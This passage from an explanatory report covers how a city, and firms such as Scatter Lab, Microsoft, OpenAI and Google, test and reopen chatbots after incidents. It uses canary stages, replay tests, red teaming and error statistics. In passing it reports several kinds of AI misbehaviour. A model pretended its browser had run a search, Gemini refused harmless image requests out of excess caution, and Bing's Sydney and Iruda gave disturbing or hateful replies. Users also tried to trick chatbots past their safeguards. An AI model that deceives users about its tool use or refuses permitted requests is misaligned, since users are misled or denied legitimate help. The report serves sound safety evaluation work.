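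In Google's example, a faulty version that fails 20% of requests but serves only 5% of traffic causes 1% of all requests to fail. Such a low overall rate makes the fault easy to overlook, so engineers have to count errors separately for each version. Hilton (2017) wrote in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that Google now assumes every new release may contain a bug, because some bugs appear only in live use. The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*. This is the company's own figure, and it is for ordinary software rather than chatbots.

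Chatbots are harder to test this way. A computer can count failed requests within seconds because they produce error codes, but only somebody who knows the law can spot a wrong answer about housing vouchers. The hypothetical city also has no old version running as a control. The nearest substitute is to compare residents who have access with those who don't yet and still use the website and the telephone. The city should compare them over the same weeks, since Google warns that comparing a service before and after a change can confuse the effect of the change with, say, the difference between a weekday and a weekend.

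### Before residents return

The city first has to find out why its chatbot told landlords they could refuse vouchers. In its guidance on testing chatbots, the University of Notre Dame asks staff to record whether each failure happened because the content was missing, the content was wrong, the chatbot didn't find it, or the chatbot's instructions were bad. Each cause needs a different repair. For example, if the city's website had no page about vouchers, improving the search wouldn't correct the chatbot's answer.

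Staff then turn the incident into permanent tests. They write the voucher question in the many ways a landlord, tenant or letting agent might ask it, and note what a correct answer must contain. They repeat the tests before every later change, because a repair can break answers that were right. They also need to run each wording many times. If the chatbot still gets one wording wrong 5% of the time, a single run will probably miss the fault, while 60 runs have about a 95% chance of exposing it.

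A developer could pass all these tests by adding one instruction about vouchers, which would leave the chatbot as unreliable as before about deposits and notice periods. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service (GDS) rules out fixes aimed at particular queries in its chatbot for the British government's website. The city can guard against such fixes by withholding some test questions from the developers, including several on related rules.

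Old conversations provide a broader test, because nobody chose them to be difficult. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe running such a test at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool.

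The researchers compared these forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When a misbehaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It also underestimated one misbehaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had run a search, by a factor of 21. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live service, which engineers may be able to remove. Until they do,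 a city should use replay to find bad answers, not to predict how rare they will be. If a forecast of one serious error a month were too low by the same factor, the city would see one every day or two.

Replay also stops after a single reply, so it shows little about long conversations like the tenant's.

The next step is to test the chatbot on live questions while it is still closed to the public. Residents keep writing to the advice desk, and for each message the chatbot drafts an answer that only staff see. Google describes a similar technique, teeing, in which engineers copy live traffic to a new system and discard its responses. If clerks write their own reply before they open the draft, the city gets two independent answers to compare, and a wrong draft harms nobody. But residents may write differently to a clerk than to a machine, and the city can't learn how they would have replied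 to the draft.

Staff then use the chatbot, asking the questions they hear at the desk and following up when an answer is vague. They know the rules well enough to notice mistakes that most residents would believe.

### Opening the doors in steps

The city can now admit residents, starting with the strict setting.

| Access | Setting | Conversations per day | Escalated per day | Missed cases expected per day | Days to reach 30,000 conversations |
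|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Strict | 500 | 104 | 0.05 | 60 |
| 25% | Strict | 2,500 | 520 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 25% | Middle | 2,500 | 148 | 1.25 | 12 |
| Everyone | Middle | 10,000 | 590 | 5 | 3 |

The city has to loosen the threshold at some point, because its clerks couldn't keep up with the strict setting at full access. It does so while access stays at 25%.

Suppose the city went straight from 25% of users at the strict setting to all users at the middle one. Staff would expect missed cases to rise from one in 10,000 conversations to five. If they found ten, the new threshold might be missing more cases than the replay predicted, or the new users might be asking harder questions. The city could tighten the threshold or narrow access, but it wouldn't know which was needed. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, partly because overlapping changes contaminate each other's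 results.

In an emergency, the city can still cut access and tighten the threshold together, because stopping the harm comes first.

### Users, subjects or actions

If the city picks its 5% at random, those residents should ask much the same questions as everyone else, so what staff learn from them will apply to the next stage. But they will also be able to ask about any subject, however risky, from the first day.

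Opening the chatbot one subject at a time lets the city keep riskier subjects closed for longer. The US Department of Veterans Affairs took a similar approach by page, according to FedScoop's *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year*. It put a test version of its chatbot on its "Contact Us" page, with a notice that the service wasn't for emergencies or medical use, and planned to add more pages later. But a month of correct answers about rubbish collection tells the city almost nothing about how well the chatbot handles tenancy law, so each new subject needs its own tests and its own gate. Residents also mix subjects, and a complaint about overflowing bins may concern a landlord trying to drive a tenant out.

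Expanding what the chatbot is permitted to do deserves the most caution. A resident can check an answer about parking permits before acting on it, but if the chatbot wrongly cancels the permit, the harm is already done. The Government Digital Service eventually wants GOV.UK Chat to move from giving answers to performing actions, according to Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations*. It is exploring AI assistants that complete tasks, and its first pilot, which was separate from GOV.UK Chat, helped 16- to 24-year-olds look at careers.

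It makes sense for the city to open most subjects to a random 5% of users, keep sending eviction cases straight to clerks, and wait to let the chatbot change residents' records until everyone has access and its answers have proved reliable.

### A sample gate

Before opening, the city writes down what has to happen before it moves from 5% to 25%, and what would make it retreat.

| | To widen access | To roll back |
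|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | None in 15,000 checked conversations | Two within seven days |
| Original failure | Every voucher test passed and no repeat in live use | One repeat sends all housing questions to clerks that day |
| Waiting time | At most 2% of escalated cases wait over 15 minutes, and nine clerks are ready for the next stage | More than 10% wait that long on two days running |
| Who decides | The head of the advice service, in writing | Any duty manager, alone |

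A serious error here is a wrong answer that could cost a resident their home, their benefits or their safety. The city needs this narrow category because it expects about 1.5 missed cases in 15,000 conversations even at the strict setting. A gate that allowed no missed cases would block a chatbot that was working as planned more than three-quarters of the time.

The University of Notre Dame blocks a launch if testing produces any harmful answer, whatever the overall score. The rule suits its test sets of 50 to 100 questions, where one harmful answer suggests a rate of 1% to 2%. It is much stricter when applied to 15,000 live conversations, because a chatbot that makes one serious error in 50,000 conversations on average would still fail about a quarter of the time. The city may decide to accept some unnecessary delay after an incident, but it should know that the rule can cause it.

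The university also tells staff to set the standard before they test, because a standard chosen afterwards "drifts to match whatever you got". For the same reason, the person who approves wider access shouldn't be the one who promised the mayor a launch date. Rolling back should require less approval. At 5% access, the chatbot that makes one serious error in 50,000 conversations has about a 0.2% chance of making two in a given week, so a duty manager who rolls back after two will rarely be wrong. The previous version must be kept ready, and staff need to rehearse the switch.

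### How little a small stage can show

If the chatbot makes a serious error with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is 3. If *n* conversations are checked and none contains a serious error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when other surgeons reported operations with no complications.

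The gate's 15,000 clean conversations rule out, with 95% confidence, a serious error rate above one in 5,000, which would mean two serious errors a day at full access. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the city needs about 30,000 clean checks, which would take 60 days at 5% access even if staff checked every conversation. A chatbot with a true rate of one in 10,000 would average one serious error a day at full access, but a week at 5% access would have only about a 30% chance of containing one. The city should therefore expect a quiet first week even from a chatbot with that error rate.

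The limit is even weaker for the subjects that matter most. If a tenth of the 15,000 conversations concern housing, debt or benefits, staff have 1,500 clean checks on those subjects, and the error rate there could still be as high as one in 500. If staff find one serious error, the upper limit becomes about 4.7/*n*, so the city would need about 47,000 checks to get back below one in 10,000.

These figures are valid only if conversations are independent and checkers catch every serious error. If fifty landlords copy the same question from a forum, they add fifty conversations but not much more information than one. If checkers notice only 80% of serious errors, 30,000 checks provide about as much evidence as 24,000 perfect ones.

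The number of conversations that staff check matters more than the number of people admitted. At 5% access, the chatbot handles about 396 conversations a day on its own. Reading them all, at two minutes each, would take 13 hours a day, which three clerks could just fit around their escalated cases. At 25% access and the strict setting, reading everything would take 66 hours a day. If staff could check only a random 200 a day, reaching 15,000 checks would take 75 days, longer than it would at 5%. Once the city has hired its ten clerks and moved to the middle setting, they could read 1,000 a day and reach 30,000 in a month.

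A 95% limit isn't a best guess, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious estimate in later decisions may backfire. It recommends combining the new data with what is already known. If the city had found one serious error in 20,000 replayed conversations and none in 15,000 live ones, simple pooling would put the rate at one in 35,000. Pooling is reasonable in principle, but replayed conversations should get much less weight than live ones because a replay can be wrong by a factor of 21.

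### Looking too often

Managers will naturally check the results every day. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that Netflix engineers likewise repeated ordinary statistical tests on canary releases as data came in, to catch faults early. Such a test keeps its stated error rate only if people use it once. If they check at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

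Netflix's engineers risked stopping good releases, but an operator eager to reopen risks approving a bad one by checking until the results look good enough. Suppose the chatbot makes an average of one serious error per 5,000 conversations, which gives it a 5% chance of completing 15,000 without one. If the city restarts the count after each error and widens access after the first clean run of 15,000, the chatbot has about an 87% chance of passing within a year, even if nobody fixes anything.

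A sequential test accounts for repeated checks of the data. The city could test whether the chatbot is bad, making a serious error in one conversation in 5,000, or good, making one in 50,000. The score starts at 1. The city multiplies it by about 1.00018 after each clean conversation, which is slightly more likely with a good chatbot, and divides it by ten after each serious error, which is ten times as likely with a bad one. The city may widen access once the score reaches 20.

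If the chatbot is bad, the score's expected value stays at 1 however long the test runs. A score that can't be negative and averages 1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so staff can check it after every conversation without raising the risk of widening access to a bad chatbot above 5%. With no serious errors, the score reaches 20 after about 16,600 conversations, or 33 days at 5% access. A single planned check would require 15,000 conversations, so being able to check every day adds about three days. Each serious error adds 26 more. Errors stay in the score, and the city can't erase them by restarting the test unless it changes the chatbot enough to justify a new one.

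The score is less suitable for deciding when to roll back, because a long clean record would hide a sudden deterioration. The sample gate therefore also has a fixed trigger of two errors in a week.

Lindon and colleagues' tests compare entire distributions, since an average can hide a fault that affects only a few people. In their example, the average time before a video starts stays the same while the longest delays get worse. The city's average waiting time could also stay the same if most residents reached a clerk slightly faster and a few waited an hour. The tests also have a rule for stopping when any remaining difference is too small to matter. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) applies the approach to counts of events such as errors, so that engineers can end a bad canary release early.

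### The people who come to break it

A random 5% of residents is a better test group than volunteers. People who join a waiting list or install a test version of an app are probably more comfortable with technology than a tenant in trouble, and perhaps more forgiving.

Neither group is likely to include many of the people who will try to make the chatbot fail again when its reopening is publicised. Reporters will paste in the voucher question that caused the incident. Others will try to get it to insult the mayor, much as users got PMX.AI to write program code within a day of its launch. During GOV.UK Chat's two public pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and its safeguards stopped them all, according to GDS in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

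By the rule of three, 508 failures in 508 attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to 0.6%. If 2,000 people tried on the day a chatbot reopened, as many as 12 might succeed. The rule also understates the risk here, because GDS could count only the attempts it recognised, and the attempts aren't independent. Anyone who finds a wording that works can post it for others to copy.

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, the operator invites people to provoke failures before the public does. This can reveal how the chatbot can fail, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues also tried to forecast changes in misbehaviour using prompts that OpenAI had kept because they had caused trouble before. These forecasts got the direction of larger changes right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replay on the same kinds of misbehaviour. However, replay can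 miss rare failures, because a million ordinary conversations have only about a one in ten chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

Red teaming can lead to lasting repairs. *Output guardrails* (2024) reports that red teaming at GDS exposed problems the developers didn't think they could solve by changing the model's instructions, so they added a separate check on each generated answer. The city should red-team its chatbot before the 5% stage and again before each widening, and add every successful attack to its permanent tests. It should keep the results out of the 3/*n* calculation, which applies only to ordinary conversations.

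### GOV.UK Chat's pilots

GOV.UK Chat shows what a public body can learn by testing a chatbot in stages, although its pilots didn't follow an incident. GDS began in 2023 with three internal phases, including red teaming, then tried the chatbot with a dozen users and invited 1,000 more. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), it reported that nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found the answers useful. But the answers weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK, and in a few cases the chatbot invented information. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

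GDS then added filters, an introduction that warned of mistakes, and links for checking answers. According to *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), experts at HMRC, the tax authority, helped to score answers during development. GDS limited the next pilot by subject, placing links on selected business pages, and limited user numbers with a waiting list. The pilot reached 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions. The chatbot left some unclear questions unanswered, so GDS had it ask users what they meant.

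In 2025, 641 people used a version of the chatbot in the GOV.UK app and asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. Accuracy had risen from 76% in GDS's earliest benchmark to 90%, and the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. GDS counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published content, and many of the answers that failed were incomplete. GDS also reported that 73% of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful, but it analysed only 45 survey responses.

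GDS opened the chatbot to all app users on 26 March 2026 without announcing it, and launched it publicly on 14 May. In between, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS saw the same level of performance as in the pilot, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users by the launch, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), so the unannounced opening had reached about 1.4% of them.

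This was a careful process, and each stage led to identifiable improvements, but it provides weaker evidence about rare, serious errors. GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot, enough to estimate average accuracy within about two percentage points. Even if none of those answers had been seriously wrong, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors would have been one in 446. Between the early tests and the latest version, GDS also moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's and changed the search, filters and instructions, so outsiders can't tell which change raised accuracy. Each time, GDS tried to improve at least one of six measures without worsening the others, which is a useful rule for any gate.

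Specialists found faults soon after the public launch. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reported on tests by Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates. He asked whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect tax-free childcare, and the chatbot replied that the scheme had no upper income limit, although parents lose eligibility at £100,000. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reported that the chatbot repeatedly refused to answer when its writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax. Which? also pointed out that people who act on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may face a penalty.

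Neidle chose questions about rules he knew were awkward, so his results don't contradict the 90% figure. But they suggest that an operator could add an inexpensive step before opening the chatbot to everyone, by letting a few independent specialists spend an afternoon asking it whatever they like.

GDS still described the chatbot as experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026). The chatbot could not hand users to an adviser when the app release began, although some people in the pilots had asked for this. An operator returning after an incident would need that handover from the first day, and would be unlikely to reopen for seven weeks unnoticed.

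## How did suspended chatbots return between 2021 and 2024?

The Government Digital Service could choose when to open GOV.UK Chat, but a company that has just suspended or restricted a chatbot is under more pressure from regulators, the press and users who want it back. Between 2021 and 2024, Scatter Lab, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google each restored a suspended or restricted service, in very different ways.

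### Iruda

Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, released Iruda (also written Lee Luda) on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It designed the chatbot as a friend with the personality of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people tried it within three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers, according to Lee's *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*.

Some users received hateful replies. Bu reported in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* that Iruda called lesbians "disgusting" and, when a user asked about being disabled, answered that such people "inevitably have to die". Users of Science of Love, a Scatter Lab app that estimates a couple's affection from their chats, also learned that the company had built Iruda from private messages they had given the app. The company replied that its privacy policy covered this and that it had removed names, numbers and addresses. It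 apologised on 11 January 2021 and suspended Iruda the next day.

Jeon Chang-bae, who chaired a Korean association for AI ethics, told Lee that the developers should have done enough simulations and beta tests before the launch. Scatter Lab had run a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people and banned the offensive words it found in their conversations. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, admitted in an interview with 채 (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that this was not enough for a chatbot that later talked to 820,000 people. If one user in 10,000 would think of a particular way to provoke it, a pilot of 2,000 has only about an 18% chance of including such a user, while 820,000 users would include about 82. Banning words was also a weak defence, because the reply about disabled people contains no obviously offensive word.

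Three days after the suspension, Scatter Lab announced that it would discard Iruda's database and conversation model once two government agencies had finished investigating (Koo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*). By August 2021, the company said it had erased the data. This left no old version to restore, but restoring one would also have brought back the misuse of private messages. The company kept the original Science of Love messages unless users asked it to delete them, and later sought users' consent again. In April 2021, the Personal Information Protection Commission ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won, about $90,000, for using personal information illegally.

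Kim said that the new chatbot would compose its own sentences instead of repeating those in its database, and that three people would check each piece of training data for discriminatory content before the model learned from it. There is no record of staff taking over live conversations. The company later added a model that detects abusive users and a system of penalties for them. These measures dealt with people who pushed Iruda into sexual conversations, but they wouldn't help someone who asked a sincere question and got a hateful answer.

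The last stage before the relaunch was a split test, in which some users get a new version and others an older one. Lee reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that the test ran from 4 to 23 October 2022. Scatter Lab then released Iruda 2.0 on its own platform on 27 October, 21 months after the suspension. The company reported that 99.56% of responses in a random sample were safe, against a target of 99%.

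That still means 44 unsafe responses in every 10,000, and the target would have allowed 100. People chat a great deal with a chatbot friend, so the risk adds up quickly. If a user received 300 replies on the first day, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would be about 73%. Scatter Lab also reported that users of the new version talked roughly 40% more each week than users of the previous model. If the rate of unsafe responses stayed constant, they would also receive about 40% more unsafe responses.

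The 99.56% figure is hard to interpret because the company's published results include neither a definition of "safe" nor the sample size. Kim himself had pointed out that a sentence like "I don't like that person" can be harmless or discriminatory depending on the context. Someone who judged single replies would therefore pass some that a reader of the whole conversation would reject. The figure also gives a crude joke the same weight as encouragement to self-harm.

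The sample size matters just as much. One unsafe response among 225 means 99.56% were safe, but by the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of unsafe responses could still be as high as 2%, twice what the target allowed. If staff found 44 among 10,000, the percentage would be the same, but the true rate would almost certainly be well below 1%.

Iruda 2.0 was still in use when UNIST, a South Korean university, later reported on 176 people who had talked to it at least three times a week for four weeks. Their loneliness scores fell by 15% on average and their social anxiety scores by 18%. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the volunteers would have felt better anyway, and the scores don't measure how often Iruda gave harmful replies.

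### Bing Chat

Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine, to a limited group of testers in February 2023. Some soon received long, very personal replies in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, an early code name (Davalos and Bass, 2024, *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*). Microsoft kept the chatbot open and shortened its conversations.

Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts to the testers, that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. It believed that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the user's tone.

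On 17 February, Microsoft limited each Bing chat session to five turns, each made up of one question and one reply, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). After five turns, users had to start a new session, and the chatbot lost the earlier conversation. Microsoft said that the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The cap therefore had little effect on most people, but those who used Bing for longer tasks complained at once, and Microsoft began to raise it.

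| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Long sessions confused the model |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Users wanted longer chats, and this would cover most people's daily use |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Part of the announced plan to restore longer chats |
| By 4 March | 8 | 100 | None reported |
| By 8 March | 8 | 120 | None reported |
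| 8 March | 10 | 120 | "Steady progress" on quality |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 | None reported |
| 27 March | 20 | 200 | None reported |

Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* described the rise from five to six turns as very slow. Microsoft defended its caution in *The new Bing and Edge*, saying that internal testing wouldn't typically reveal such long and intricate sessions. Three days later, Microsoft raised the daily limit and stopped counting ordinary searches towards it, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023).

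Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, confirmed the move to eight turns per session on 4 March (Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023)). gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* linked the increase to a new tagging system that helped the model distinguish the user's words from search results and its own replies, and took the higher limit as a sign that the tags worked. The higher limit is weak evidence of this, since Microsoft could have raised it for other reasons, including the complaints. Shortly afterwards the limit briefly fell back to six by mistake, which Parakhin called a "regression" (Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*).

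Yusuf Mehdi, another Microsoft executive, gave the clearest reason for a later step. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) quoted him on 8 March as writing that engineers' progress on quality had given the company confidence to expand the test. Huculak's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) recorded the last two rises. Microsoft's Michael Schechter acknowledged the final one, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

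Microsoft quadrupled the limit on conversation length in 38 days. The increase on 14 March reached the length at which the company had first seen problems, and the next increase exceeded it. The limit then no longer kept users out of the risky range, so their safety depended on whether the repairs had worked.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes how the company tested the chatbot using a program that simulated users in conversation with it. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with people's. Microsoft updated these measurements whenever it changed the product, but the document doesn't include the results. The company announced that 71% of testers had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs up in the first week. That rating was a poor guide to the disturbing conversations, which began in the same period.

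Outsiders couldn't credit any improvement to a single change, because Microsoft was altering the chatbot daily. At about the time of the first rises, it also added a turn counter and a choice of tones, and loosened some behaviour that had "unnecessarily constrained responses".

Microsoft also limited access to Bing Chat through a waiting list that predated the incident. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported that Microsoft was testing immediate access for some people. On 4 May, Microsoft (2023) said real-world testing had allowed it to open the service to more users. Throughout, filters could block a reply, change the subject or send the user to an ordinary web search. Staff reviewed concerns users reported, but Microsoft described no way for a person to take over a live conversation.

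By February 2024 the chatbot was called Copilot, and Microsoft was investigating new complaints. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, had asked whether he should "end it all". Copilot told him that he had a lot to live for, then suggested in the same reply that he might not. A cap on turns can't prevent a failure within a single reply. Microsoft blamed prompts that people had written to get round its safety systems, while Fraser said he had done nothing sneaky.

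### ChatGPT in Italy

In Italy the dispute was mainly about personal data. The Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, opened an inquiry after press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante objected that OpenAI didn't tell users it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for collecting it on such a scale and had no system for checking ages (Paganini, *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy's demands*, 2023). Sam Altman said the company would stop offering ChatGPT in Italy (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023).

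After a video meeting and two letters from OpenAI, the regulator set nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

| | OpenAI had to | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, including the data of non-users | 30 April |
| 2 | Let people in Italy object to its use of data about them obtained from third parties | 30 April |
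| 3 | Let them correct false personal information in ChatGPT's output, or erase it if correction was impossible | 30 April |
| 4 | Show users a privacy notice before they registered, or when existing users first came back | 30 April |
| 5 | Base training on users' data on consent or legitimate interest, not on a contract | 30 April |
| 6 | Let users object to that training, if it relied on legitimate interest | 30 April |
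| 7 | Ask every user in Italy for their age and turn away those who gave one under 18 | 30 April |
| 8 | Submit a plan for age checks to exclude under-13s, and older minors without parental consent | 31 May, to start by 30 September |
| 9 | Run an information campaign in the main Italian media | 15 May |

The press release from the regulator, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), said that ChatGPT could return only after OpenAI had met seven conditions due by 30 April. It came back on 28 April. ANSA (2023) reported that the Garante acknowledged the additional information and the accessible ways for people to exercise their rights. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* mentions an online opt-out form, a fuller privacy policy and a page welcoming users back that linked to the policy.

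OpenAI's spokesman said the company had "met or clarified" the issues, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). This is slightly weaker than saying it had fully met all seven, but the Garante accepted the result. The age-checking plan and the campaign were still to come.

These conditions controlled ChatGPT's return because an outside authority had set them in advance and could reimpose the block. But Italian users all regained access at once rather than in stages. An official could verify most of the seven conditions by reading a web page or going through registration. OpenAI didn't have to show how often ChatGPT made false statements about people, or how many of those statements its correction tool fixed. The age check relied on the age users entered, so a 12-year-old could pass it by lying.

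The regulator kept investigating, and in December 2024 Garante Privacy (2024) announced a €15 million fine and ordered a six-month information campaign. It had also found that OpenAI lacked an adequate system for verifying ages, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. Evidently the regulator did not consider public information and age verification, the subjects of the last two conditions, to be settled. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period.

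OpenAI challenged the Garante's decision before the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reported that the court ruled only on jurisdiction. Its judgment therefore neither confirms nor rejects the Garante's findings about how OpenAI had handled personal data.

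### Gemini's images of people

Google withdrew one feature of its Gemini chatbot and left the rest running. In February 2024, about three weeks after Gemini began generating pictures of people, users were sharing its images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Google switched off images of people on 22 February, Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* reported.

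The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. A looser threshold might have reduced these false alarms, but it would not have fixed the images of Vikings. Fixing those required Gemini to get better at distinguishing requests where a range was appropriate from requests where it was not.

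Both faults resulted from precautions Google took to avoid violent and sexual images, depictions of real people, and pictures in which everyone had the same ethnicity. Fixing a fault can easily cause the opposite one, so tests before a relaunch should include both a request for "someone walking a dog", where variety is welcome, and a request for a Viking, where historical accuracy limits it.

Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, but said he couldn't promise that Gemini would never again produce offensive results. This was more realistic than the charity NEDA's promise to have "everything ironed out" before relaunching Tessa. He didn't say what the tests had to show, so outsiders had no standard for judging whether the feature was ready. Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people months later, starting with a limited group of users.

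### Comparing the four returns

| | Users | Subjects or features | Conversation length | Staff take over live cases | Safety figure published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iruda | Three-week test before release, penalties for abuse | Filters on offensive language | No limit reported | None documented | 99.56% of responses safe |
| Bing Chat | Waiting list | Filters on some questions and replies | 5 turns, rising to 20 | None documented | None |
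| ChatGPT in Italy | Adults only, by stated age | None in the conditions | None in the conditions | None documented | None required |
| Gemini's images | Limited group at first | Images of people switched off | None announced | None documented | None in the February statement |

Iruda's return comes closest to a phased relaunch, because Scatter Lab tested the new version on users and had a numerical target. It is unclear whether the company set that target before the test. Microsoft proceeded in many steps without publishing the conditions for any of them. Conditions were published for the return in Italy, but it did not happen in stages.

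Microsoft's cap is the easiest of these restrictions to copy because an operator can impose it in a day without extra staff. It also changes the chatbot's behaviour, whereas New York only strengthened the warnings on its MyCity chatbot. But a cap suits faults that develop over a long conversation, and the hypothetical city's chatbot could give a landlord the wrong answer about vouchers in its first reply. A five-turn limit would also cut off the tenant who mentions only in his sixth message that the locks will change on Friday, and a new session would begin without the facts he had already given.

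None of the four companies documented handing a live conversation over from the chatbot to a person, though some may have had arrangements they never described. The gap matters most for Iruda, because many of its users were teenagers and Kim said that for some of them it was "the only friend that loved them". After the suspension, people wrote to the company asking what they should do without it.

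The number of users alone doesn't rule out such a handover. If one in 1,000 of Iruda's 820,000 users had needed a person on the same day, staff would have had 820 cases. At eight minutes a case, the city's figure, that is about 109 hours of work, enough to fill ten-hour days for 11 people. A start-up might find that hard to afford, but 820 cases is only about 40% more than the 590 a day that the city expects at its middle setting.

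## How did Anthropic and OpenAI tighten safeguards and later loosen them?

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each tightened the safeguards on a chatbot and began to relax them within months. Both relied mainly on fallback, which sends risky messages to another model rather than to staff. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop users from harming other people, while OpenAI wanted to protect users in distress.

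### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. A small group of organisations that defend computer systems got Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic considered the model good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to make cyberattacks much easier. It therefore gave Fable 5 classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and large-scale attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detected such a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

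Anthropic made these classifiers broad on purpose. It blocked almost all biology questions at first because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). At launch the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist could expect the weaker model to answer most work questions.

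Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologized for restricting some requests about AI development without telling the affected users (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The company explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. It called its decision to hide the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and promised a visible fallback. Users can't report a false alarm if they don't know that a safeguard has intervened, so hiding safeguards also removes one way for an operator to learn that they are too strict.

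### How the safety margin works

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited requests include writing ransomware. High-risk requests, such as how to break into a network, come from both criminals and security professionals. Low-risk requests are mostly defensive, such as listing the systems a company has exposed to the internet, and benign ones include ordinary debugging. The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups, but as a safety margin they also block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones.

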